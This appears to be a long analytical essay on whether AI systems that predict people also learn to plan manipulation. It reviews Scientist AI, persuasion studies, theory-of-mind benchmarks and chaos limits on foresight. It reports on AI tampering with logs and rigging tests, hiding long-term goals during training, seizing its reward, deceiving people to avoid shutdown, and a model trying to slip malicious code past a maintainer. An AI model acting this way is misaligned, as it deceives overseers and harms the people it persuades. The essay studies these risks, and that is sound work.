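The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit, LawZero, want an AI that understands everything it can, including people, but doesn't care what happens. They call it "Scientist AI". In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system can do in the world). They want to increase intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and affordances.

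*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central part of the design, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context. Before training, software would turn most text into records of who said what. For example, "this investment is safe" would become "a salesman said that this investment is safe". Whether the investment is safe would be a separate statement with its own probability. The aim is for the Predictor to learn why people say things without learning to talk or behave as they do.

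Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the Predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. Rewarding accuracy alone isn't enough, as the warranty example shows. Suppose the salesperson sees each forecast and gives up on any customer whose forecast is zero. An honest forecast of 10% still gets an average penalty of 0.09, but a forecast of zero gets no penalty, because the salesperson's giving up makes it come true. If the shop kept training its model on how these forecasts turned out, it would be rewarding the model for influencing the salesperson.

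Bengio and colleagues avoid this by training on a fixed dataset. If a forecast affects the world, a record of what happened can go into a later Predictor's training data, but only as an ordinary observation.

They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Their result has this form:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the share of possible Predictors that are dangerous, before training favours any of them. To be cautious, Bengio and colleagues compare only Predictors with about the same training error and use the highest share they find at any level of error. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could make them at most a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million. (I chose these numbers only to illustrate the formula.)

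Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a Predictor could cause the kind of harm they consider only by understating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training directly rewards this. Both expectations rest on reasonable arguments, not measurements. C could be large if something that training does reward also made the Predictor understate danger as a side effect.

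The argument also leaves out harm that a single wrong answer could cause. That matters for persuasion, because a minister who trusted the system might act on that answer and make a disastrous decision. The design is also unfinished, since Bengio and colleagues say what the software that rewrites the text must do but don't provide a working version.

### Putting a predictor in a loop

Anyone with a good predictor can turn it into a planner by adding a goal and a search. A short program could generate a thousand sales messages, use the predictor to estimate how well each would work, and send the best one, all without biasing the predictor's estimates.

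In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model only predicted people's reactions, but using its predictions to choose between draft replies made chatbots more persuasive.

Hubinger suggests that a separate search may not be necessary. A world model that can work out someone's best action probably has to do some searching itself. A fraudster might therefore just ask the model what the world's best salesman would write to a particular customer, then copy the answer. Bengio's Predictor would be less convenient because it gives only probabilities, so the messages would have to come from elsewhere, though an ordinary language model could write them.

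However, a model that predicts well may be bad at planning. Suppose the shop has mostly offered discounts to customers who were about to leave. Its records will show that customers who get discounts often leave, and a model trained on those records may predict this accurately. A planner that treated this pattern as evidence that discounts make customers leave would stop offering them, even if the discounts persuaded people to stay.

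Searching for the option with the highest estimate also tends to select one that the model has overestimated. Suppose a thousand messages each have a true 10% chance of producing a sale, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest estimate will typically be about 20%, but that message's true chance will be 10%.

These problems weaken the loop but don't prevent it from working. The person running it can send different messages to customers at random, see which ones work and correct the model.

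Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the Predictor as part of an agent, and that their guarantees don't cover the whole agent. They also propose surrounding the Predictor with code that can take actions. The Predictor would estimate the risk of harm and block anything too dangerous. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio now believes this kind of predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be as reliable in practice, and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. Even if it works, somebody with their own copy could remove the safety check and give the agent a different goal.

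### Training on results

A system could also learn to influence the world if its developers train it on real-world results. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument in *Mechanism 1*, a comment on Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's essay *AI will change the world but won't take it over*.

Christiano gives the example of an AI that writes code for a business. Its developers could judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its decisions, or they could run the code and see what users say in the first hour. Running it is often a better test, so companies will be tempted to train on the results. But this training rewards anything that makes the first hour look good, including code that hides complaints, fakes user reports or tampers with the logs.

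An AI can manipulate people without planning to. A hoverfly's stripes scare birds away because they look like a wasp's, but the fly has no idea what its stripes do. Training can likewise favour manipulative replies even if the model never predicts their effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* similarly attributes chatbots' flattery to developers training them to please people.

Christiano is most worried about what companies would do after discovering the tampering. Suppose they find out a month later and train the AI not to do it again. It might learn not to tamper, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that people would notice within a month. In the second case, it would have to think a month ahead instead of an hour.

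Companies could also select for long-term goals without meaning to. If 95% of AI systems had short-term goals and were caught tampering, while 5% had long-term goals and behaved well for the time being, companies would keep the 5%. Christiano guessed there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

One critic replied that companies have good reason to stop this because it would hurt them too. Most of the harm from a factory's carbon emissions falls on other people, but software that fakes its results deceives the company's own managers. Christiano agreed that tampering would probably annoy companies somewhat, and he didn't expect AI to be very good at it at first. But he thought companies might retrain the AI until the visible problem went away and then stop looking. That is plausible, because a company that no longer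 sees tampering can't easily tell whether the tampering has stopped.

Another commenter asked how an AI could learn long-term planning from short tasks. Christiano replied that language models are trained only to predict the next word but still have a reasonable understanding of how the world changes over long periods. An AI could therefore get its world model from predicting text and its goals from later training.

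Developers may be able to reduce the incentive to tamper by changing how they give rewards. Reinforcement learning usually gives an action some credit for rewards that come later. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner described a method that removes this credit and rewards each action only for whether an overseer approves of it.

Suppose an AI first writes a test and then writes a program that has to pass it:

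| First action | Approval now | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an honest test | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Write a rigged test | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Ordinary training favours the rigged test because its total is higher, but Lindner's method favours the honest test because it gets more approval now. If the overseer didn't notice the rigging and approved of both tests equally, the method would favour neither.

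Lindner acknowledged that an AI could still use bad means to win approval within a single step. This is a serious limitation for persuasion, because one message can flatter or deceive the overseer. The AI may also miss good long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an intelligent enough agent might go beyond faking results and take control of its own reward. A bear cub may do tricks for fish, but once it is grown it can take the fish by force. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory, so an AI that could change that number could give itself the maximum reward for as long as nobody stopped it. It would then have a reason to deceive people until it was powerful enough to prevent them from switching it off.

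This argument works for an agent that tries to maximise its long-term reward, but training may not produce one. The same paper describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. It had learned an unintended goal, but that goal wasn't to maximise reward.

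An unintended goal could still be dangerous. In another comment on the same essay, Christiano argued that an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well during training so that its developers wouldn't change that goal. The developers could then learn very little about its goal from its good behaviour. He called the idea speculative, but thought there was about a 25% chance that it would become a serious problem that simple attempts couldn't fix.

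The same could happen inside Bengio's Predictor, since a Predictor with a hidden goal could also serve that goal by answering accurately during training. Bengio and colleagues reply that the goal would either show up in the Predictor's explanations or require coordinated errors about danger, which training penalises. This is reassuring only if the training questions are similar enough to the questions on which the Predictor would lie.

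### Does difficult research require planning?

An AI might also learn to plan because research requires it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, summarises this view in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks there are deep reasons why training an AI to make major scientific progress would be dangerous by default.

Good researchers know when to abandon an approach. They ask why they wanted it to work and how else they could get what they were after. Part of the concern, as a commenter on Karnofsky's discussion describes it, is that an AI might ask the same questions about the goals its developers gave it. If they told it to work out how to build an AI that accepts correction, and it found that this was impossible as they had described it, it might look for loopholes that satisfied the goal it had actually learned.

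Research also involves choosing actions for their effects. A chemist may choose an experiment because its result will show which of two theories is right. The value of each outcome, V(o), is how much she would learn from it. An AI that chose experiments well would have all the parts of a planner, and somebody might be able to give it a different goal.

An AI that can plan an experiment on molecules may be quite bad at planning to deceive a guard, because deceiving the guard requires a good model of him or her. A theorem-proving program can search through millions of possible proofs without any model of people.

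The AI researcher Richard Ngo was more optimistic than Yudkowsky when they debated this subject in 2021. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which he wrote afterwards, starts from the observation that AI has solved several "grand challenges" with much less generality than people expected. Chess is one example, but it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so we may not learn much from it about research that takes months and has no agreed measure of success.

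The commenter on Karnofsky's discussion also thinks Soares exaggerates how much research depends on abandoning failed approaches. The commenter believes the hard part is finding useful and correct pieces of a theory among a vast number of possibilities, and that replacing the wrong pieces is then relatively quick. If so, an AI could make a lot of progress without questioning its goals very often.

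An AI that runs long research projects will probably have to plan, but how much its plans must account for people depends on the job. It could analyse data from a particle collider without thinking about anyone's motives. If it also had to win funding and manage staff, it would have to predict how people would react and choose what to tell them.

### Unprompted use and deliberate misuse

Separating prediction from planning does more to stop an AI from manipulating people on its own initiative than to stop someone else from using it to manipulate them. The designs differ in how much protection they offer against each:

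| System | Would it manipulate people unprompted? | Could someone use it to manipulate people? |
|---|---|---|
| STEM AI | Probably not, and it would be bad at it | Only with difficulty, unless they taught it about people |
| Scientist AI's Predictor | Unlikely, if Bengio's assumptions hold | Yes, by adding a goal and a search |
| Chatbot trained to please users | It might, for example through flattery | Yes, if they could get past its refusals |
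| Agent trained to maximise sales | It might, if manipulation increased sales | Yes, by changing what it sells |

These are judgements about the designs. How current models behave is a question for experiments.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse. A company could reduce that risk by keeping the Predictor on its own computers and monitoring its use. The company could fairly easily notice someone asking the Predictor to compare a thousand versions of a message to the same pensioner. But if a criminal stole a copy, the company could no longer see what he asked, and the Predictor's lack of goals wouldn't stop him from using it for his own goals.

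## Do systems that predict people also plan how to influence them?

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to understand people's actions in terms of their beliefs, desires and feelings. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Language models can pass written versions of this test, though some have failed when researchers changed the details slightly.

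To pass, you only have to predict what Sally will do, and a rule of thumb such as "people look where they last saw something" is enough. To get her to look in the box instead, you have to realise that she still believes the marble is in the basket, then find something to say or do that will change her mind. Psychologists call this *planning theory of mind*. A system could be good at predicting people and bad at planning how to change their beliefs, so researchers have begun to test for planning directly.

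### The MindGames task

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game called MindGames in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. A persuader chats with a target, who has to choose one of three policy proposals. In one version, each proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged each of three things: the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five and has its own likes and dislikes.

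In the paper's example, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target starts out preferring C. The target likes safety, speed and trust, and doesn't know four facts:

- A speeds up development.
- C reduces safety.
- B speeds up development.
- B increases public trust.

The table shows how the target's choice changes if it adds a point for each effect it likes and subtracts one for each it dislikes. The starting scores are invented, but the changes follow from the four facts.

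| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it knew at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also the facts about A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

So the persuader has to reveal the facts about A and C and keep quiet about B. The researchers designed every game this way, so a persuader who reveals nothing or everything fails.

In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to find out, usually by asking.

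The target in the first experiment was a simple program that the researchers call a rational bot. It answers questions truthfully but gives no other information. It accepts every fact it is given and always picks the proposal with the highest score, so flattery and eloquence have no effect on it.

Revealing facts at random rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. If a persuader picks a fact at random *n* times, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is:

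P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of never picking a harmful fact. The part in square brackets is the chance of picking both necessary facts, given that none of the picks was harmful. The best number of picks is six, which gives a 7.5% chance of winning.

### What happened

The researchers compared o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, with human persuaders. In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as targets, and the researchers assigned them likes and dislikes. In the third, the targets had their own opinions, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

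| Target | Hidden: o3 | Hidden: people | Revealed: o3 | Revealed: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own opinions | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the target thought. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). It seems to have revealed facts before it had the information to decide which ones to withhold.

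But o3 could clearly do some planning about how to influence the bot. When it could see what the bot knew and liked, it found the right facts to reveal about three times as often as people did. Moore and colleagues divide the task into getting information about the target and using it to work out what to say. o3 was very good at working out what to say but weak at getting the information.

That weakness mattered much less with human targets. In the hidden role-play games, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game on average but still won about half the games. In both experiments with human targets, its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in the revealed condition but not in the hidden condition.

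The researchers also calculated what the bot would have chosen after each of the hidden role-play conversations. Both o3 and the human persuaders would have persuaded it in only 2% of their conversations. They therefore won mostly in ways that wouldn't have worked on the bot.

People were easier to persuade than the bot, partly because they volunteered what they wanted without being asked. They were also often willing to switch when two proposals seemed equally good, while the bot stuck with the one it had preferred earlier. Some persuaders may also have changed what their targets cared about. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

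The human targets don't seem to have lost much by being persuaded. In the role-play games, 61% of their choices were the same as the bot would have made, 20% were different but equally good, and 19% were better, with almost none worse. So these results aren't evidence that o3 can get people to act against their interests.

### Persuasion without planning

Moore and colleagues conclude that a system can be persuasive without planning theory of mind. Their results support this for cooperative listeners and fit the experiments in which AI beat debaters mainly by making more claims. People don't seem to do much of this planning in ordinary persuasion either. The human persuaders asked 6.1 questions per game with the bot, but only 1.6 with people playing a role.

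However, the experiments with human targets were fairly small. The researchers kept only 184 of 413 role-play games and 146 of 422 games about real opinions. They dropped the rest mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the preferences the target was supposed to have. The 94% in the table is 17 wins in 18 games.

It is also unclear why o3 failed against the bot, and the researchers mention several possible causes besides a poor understanding of minds. o3 may have had trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of what information it had and lacked. It may have relied on its partner to be more helpful, since it learned from human conversations in which people usually volunteer relevant information. The program that sorted its messages into questions and disclosures may also have made mistakes.

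*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which won about 20% of its hidden games. Suggesting that it ask questions didn't help. When the researchers showed it an example of a successful game, it won 60%. When they replaced free conversation with a fixed menu that made it choose between asking and revealing on every turn, it won 80%.

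Each of these variants had only 20 games, but the improvements are large and suggest that o1-preview could use information about the target well once something led it to ask. Asking more questions wasn't enough by itself, because models without o1-preview's reasoning training also did so in these variants and didn't win more often.

If that is right, the gap may be easy to close. Someone who wanted to use such a model to manipulate people could give it an example or a list of permitted moves, and developers could train it to ask more questions.

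The bot is an odd substitute for a person, but it resembles the people who matter most in the catastrophe stories, such as guards and security engineers, who are supposed to be careful about volunteering information and to judge requests on their merits. Moore and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that people may still be better than models like o3 at persuading listeners who think carefully about what they hear. A real guard might also lie or refuse to answer, which would make persuasion harder for humans and AIs alike.

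### Newer models

No published study seems to have rerun MindGames on the leading models of late 2026. The closest newer test, in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), required models to change characters' beliefs through actions instead of talk. A model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine was in the kitchen, it could let her see the machine there, send her out and then move the machine. Harder tasks involved several beliefs at once, or beliefs about what somebody else believed.

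The researchers also turned each task into a set of questions. They wrote a story in which the characters ended up with the required beliefs, then asked the model what each character believed. Prediction and planning can therefore be compared on the same material. The table gives the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Produced the required beliefs |
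|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at predicting what characters would believe, but it could produce those beliefs only about a third of the time. So skill at predicting beliefs doesn't guarantee skill at changing them. GPT-5 showed no such gap. It was also the only model to beat the 40 human participants, although its success on the same tasks varied more than theirs between settings, such as a hotel and a military base.

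Part of the difference between the two columns may come from the difficulty of carrying out a series of actions, rather than of reasoning about minds. A model can answer questions one at a time, but producing three beliefs at once takes several actions that don't undo one another. GPT-5 may simply be better at long sequences of actions.

These tasks were also easier than real manipulation. The characters had no plans of their own and did whatever the model told them to. The model controlled everything they saw, so it didn't have to find out what they believed. The test therefore covers the part of MindGames that o3 was already good at, and it doesn't show whether newer models have learned to find out what people believe by asking them.

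There is a little evidence that GPT-5 did not plan how to influence people. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tested how well models manage information in conversations where each participant knows different things. On its measure of how well participants sought the information they needed, people scored 0.78 and the best model, GPT-5 with extra coaching on theory of mind, scored 0.32. The human figure comes from only five scenarios with three people in each, but the difference is large.

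So by GPT-5, models had probably caught up with ordinary people at working out how to make someone believe something in a simple setting, but not at finding out what somebody thinks. GPT-5 is now several versions old, and models have improved quickly at other things, so the remaining gap may have closed.

Every model was worse at creating false beliefs than true ones, which Slater and colleagues see as a hopeful sign. This is only mildly reassuring, because people showed the same pattern and the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the model best at deception.

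### Failing to act on what it knows

o3 lost to the bot partly because it lacked information it could have asked for. An AI system can also have the information it needs and fail to use it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. It had to cross a nine-by-nine grid, collecting a key to unlock a door on the way to a goal. It could see the whole grid at every step.

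The researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate what it believed about its position, the key and the door. They used its moves to estimate how much it valued being in each state. They then calculated:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

Both expected values depend on the model's estimated beliefs. Suppose that, given those beliefs, moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving up 0.3. The gap is then zero if the model moves right and 0.5 if it moves up, even if its beliefs are wrong.

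Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The researchers could read the model's exact position from its internal activity 35% of the time before reasoning and only 13% afterwards, so reasoning didn't seem to help by making the model better at tracking where it was. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall was in the way and then walked into it.

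The size of the gap is uncertain, and some of it may be measurement error, because the estimated values predicted the model's moves poorly. They predicted 29% of moves before the model reasoned and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. Forcing a model to act without reasoning may also make it look less competent than it would be in normal use.

Okcu and colleagues tested one small model on one grid with no people in it, so we can infer little from their results about how a leading model would treat a person. But other tests have found similar problems. On 238 of Slater's false-belief tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly but then failed to carry out the task. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which looked mainly at open-weight models, found that their internal beliefs could be much more accurate than their stated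 ones, and that their beliefs became less coherent as an interaction went on.

Relying on this gap for safety would be unwise. It shrank when a small model had time to reason, and GPT-5 showed no clear sign of it on Slater's tasks. Such a gap also makes a model harder to assess, because a test of its knowledge about people may reveal little about how it would use that knowledge.

### From long software tasks to people

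Winning somebody's trust can take weeks, so a manipulator may also need to keep working toward a goal through a long task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this ability with a *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, so the horizon isn't the length of time the model can work alone.

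*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked. The trend is more reliable than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

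Models can therefore plan and carry out much longer software projects than they could a year ago. But it's hard to say how much of this skill would carry over to influencing people. METR (2026) said in January that none of its tasks involved going back and forth with a person, although most human projects that last months require collaboration. It also found that horizons were about as long for maths as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Nobody has measured whether the gap is that large for dealing with people, but if it were, a 27-hour horizon for software would correspond to one of about 16 to 40 minutes.

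METR's November update added some tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks lack the quick, automatic checks that make software easy to practise on, though neither involves influencing anyone. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and maths, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

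Planning is also harder with people than with software. A programmer who breaks something can usually restore the previous version and try again, but a persuader in MindGames who has told the target about proposal B can't take it back. Moore and colleagues found that o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. Human persuaders had won none of their hidden games after one message, but 20% by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

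A planner also has to know how people's reactions depend on what it does. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people play a cooperation game with five AI agents that had different personalities, then asked eight open-weight models to predict what each person would do. People cooperated more with the agreeable agent than with the extraverted one, but the models predicted almost the same behavior with both, so their predictions would be little use for deciding how to treat somebody. The models also tended to take people at their word. Reading the conversations made their predictions more accurate when people did what they had said they would do, and less accurate when they didn't.

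Some skills that models learn from long software projects should still help them influence people, such as breaking a job into steps and trying something else when a step fails. Mythos 5 tried and failed to talk a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The attempt shows that a model can make and follow a plan that depends on how somebody will react, though it isn't evidence of great skill.

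Researchers could extend METR's method to tasks of this kind by recording how long skilled fundraisers or negotiators take to win over volunteers who start out opposed to them, then measuring how often models succeed with similar people. The volunteers would need to be free to change the subject, discuss the conversations with one another and stop replying.

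## How far ahead can any system foresee the effects of its actions?

A planner can't plan further ahead than it can predict, and some stories about AI catastrophes don't account for this. In one of them, an AI confined to a computer says something that makes its user speak to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with microscopic factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) rejects the story because, somewhere along the chain, a tiny uncertainty would grow until no intelligence could predict what would happen next. Most of the other stories require less foresight, but some still require a lot.

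### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's measurement of the starting conditions is off by d, then after time t the forecast will be off by roughly:

error = d × e^(λt)

The number λ (lambda) measures how quickly errors grow. Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance T. Setting the error equal to T and solving for t gives the horizon, which is how far ahead the forecaster can usefully predict:

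horizon = (1/λ) × ln(T/d)

The horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so large improvements in measurement extend it only slightly. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. Adding the same amount again requires another thousandfold improvement.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball moving without friction among three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. If two balls start on slightly different paths, they hit the first disk at different points on its curve and bounce off at different angles. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2 × 5/2 = 5 times as far apart as before. This happens at every bounce, so the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

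| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| A thousand times smaller | 7.6 |
| A million times smaller (about the width of an atom) | 11.9 |

Nobody can usefully measure the ball's starting position much more precisely than in the last row, because quantum mechanics would then make its speed less certain. Even a superintelligence with perfect cameras and unlimited computing power therefore couldn't predict the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces. To predict 24, it would need a starting error about 240 million times smaller than an atom.

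The weather is also chaotic. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, say that after about 10 days, detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. Forecasts for the next few days have improved roughly linearly. Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because exponentially more computing power has gone into a problem that gets exponentially harder, as we would expect from the horizon formula.

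Even where prediction has a limit, existing methods may not have reached it. Google DeepMind says that its AI model forecasts a hurricane's path five days ahead about as accurately as a leading conventional model does three and a half days ahead. Meteorologists had already worked on the problem for decades, with excellent data and some of the world's largest computers, but a better method added about a day and a half of lead time, which is a lot for somebody deciding whether to evacuate a city.

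Chaos also rules out only some kinds of prediction. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular afternoon next March, but average temperatures there will predictably be lower in March than in July. In some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably, though in many they are stable enough to plan around.

### Predicting a brain

If an AI could simulate a person exactly, it could test thousands of messages on the simulation and send the real person one that worked. AI Impacts argues that chaos may make this impossible. Neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically start to swamp the prediction in less than a second. Even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would soon stop matching the original wherever the brain's activity was chaotic.

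AI Impacts concludes that people may be harder to "hack" than some writers assume. The best available model of a person might be a set of rules of thumb, like the ones people already use on one another. If a person's exact reaction is unpredictable, it is also less plausible that a system could find the exact image or sentence that would make them do something bizarre.

This is a strong argument against complete control of a person, but a weak one against ordinary persuasion. A shop assistant can't predict a customer's next sentence, let alone the activity of their neurons, but may know that one customer in five buys the warranty when told what repairs cost. AI Impacts accepts that much of human behavior is predictable, because some of the brain's activity isn't chaotic and some of the chaos has stable averages. A simulated customer might still be useful for comparing sales pitches even if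 it never said quite what the real one would, as long as it bought about as often.

The argument also doesn't show how much better than people an AI could use rules of thumb. AI Impacts suggested looking at the most effective brainwashing people have managed, but had not done so. That would show how effectively humans can brainwash one another, and the limit for an AI could be higher.

### Barak and Edelman's argument

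In *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman distinguish systems with short-term goals from systems that plan long strategies. A short-term goal produces something that people can judge on its merits when it is finished, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. No one can be confident that a long-term strategy, such as a plan to make a country richer over a generation, is good until it has been carried out.

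Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The further ahead a planner looks, and the more people its plan involves, the less predictable the results are.
2. Beyond some point, even the most sophisticated predictions are no better than simple rules of thumb.
3. So extra intelligence helps much less with long-term strategy than with short-term work.
4. People will have AI systems to do their short-term work for them.
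5. So an AI that plans long strategies won't have an overwhelming advantage over people who use short-term AI.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which the human chief executive can understand and check. An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it could find strategies too complicated to explain, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of what happens in thousands of possible continuations. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly.

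They are also sceptical about social manipulation, one of Bostrom's six superpowers. They say that being much more intelligent doesn't help much with persuasion, and give the example of trying to talk a dog into giving up its bone.

The dog is a poor example, though. It can't follow an argument, so a person's advantage in language doesn't help. One reply to the essay also pointed out that people are much better than other dogs at getting a bone from a dog, because they can distract it or offer it something nicer. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at marketing, which is largely persuasion, and at hacking, which they class with engineering. So even if they are right about long-term strategy, a very intelligent system could be excellent at breaking into computers and selling things.

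### Are leaders unusually intelligent?

Barak and Edelman support their argument with data on Swedish men, who took cognitive tests when they entered the army.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousands of kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
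| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |

The people who make the longest-term decisions earn the most but don't have the highest cognitive test scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

Critics replied that this doesn't follow if leaders need anything besides intelligence. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends equally on ten unrelated traits, such as intelligence, charisma, energy and luck, and that companies hire people who are three standard deviations above average overall. Those people would be only 3/√10, or about 0.95, standard deviations above average in intelligence, which is close to the Swedish figure for large companies. Yet in this example an extra point of intelligence always helps as much as an extra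 point of charisma. A machine that was ten standard deviations above average in intelligence and average in the other nine traits would be slightly better at the job than the people the companies hired.

AI Impacts adds that any trade-off between intelligence and charisma would also explain the scores. The way people enter these professions may matter too, since medical schools choose students largely by exam results and mayors don't have to pass an exam.

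The data are therefore weak evidence about machines. They suggest that, within the human range, being cleverer isn't enough to put someone in charge, but they don't cover intelligence far outside that range.

### Is chaos the right model?

Another critic argued that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. The standard results apply to systems that stay within fixed bounds, like the weather, whose temperatures and wind speeds stay within a limited range. Such a system eventually settles into a stable pattern of probabilities that doesn't depend on its starting point. But economies and technologies have grown for centuries without settling into such a pattern. A planner that gains resources or develops a new technology early may keep its advantage for a long time, even if it can't predict the details of what follows.

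Barak answered that the future has a predictable part and a noisy part, and that a fairly simple rule captures the predictable part best. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so they lose their advantage in the long run. The critic objected that slow and fast processes happen at the same time, so a planner can start from the slow ones, decide where it wants to be in ten years, and work backwards to what to do this week.

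Both have a point. "Build up savings and don't make enemies" is a good long-term strategy that requires almost no cleverness, which is consistent with Barak's answer. But carrying it out takes skill every day. Two investors who follow the same simple rule can end up with very different amounts of money if one is slightly better at picking shares.

The third step of the argument also doesn't follow from the first two, because a limit on how well anyone can predict doesn't show that people are anywhere near it. AI Impacts, which takes chaos more seriously than most, thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos, because finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself hard. One reply to Heninger and Johnson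 described an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever people thinking at a hundred times normal speed. It would be far from omniscient but obviously far more capable than we are.

### Testing the claim on forecasts

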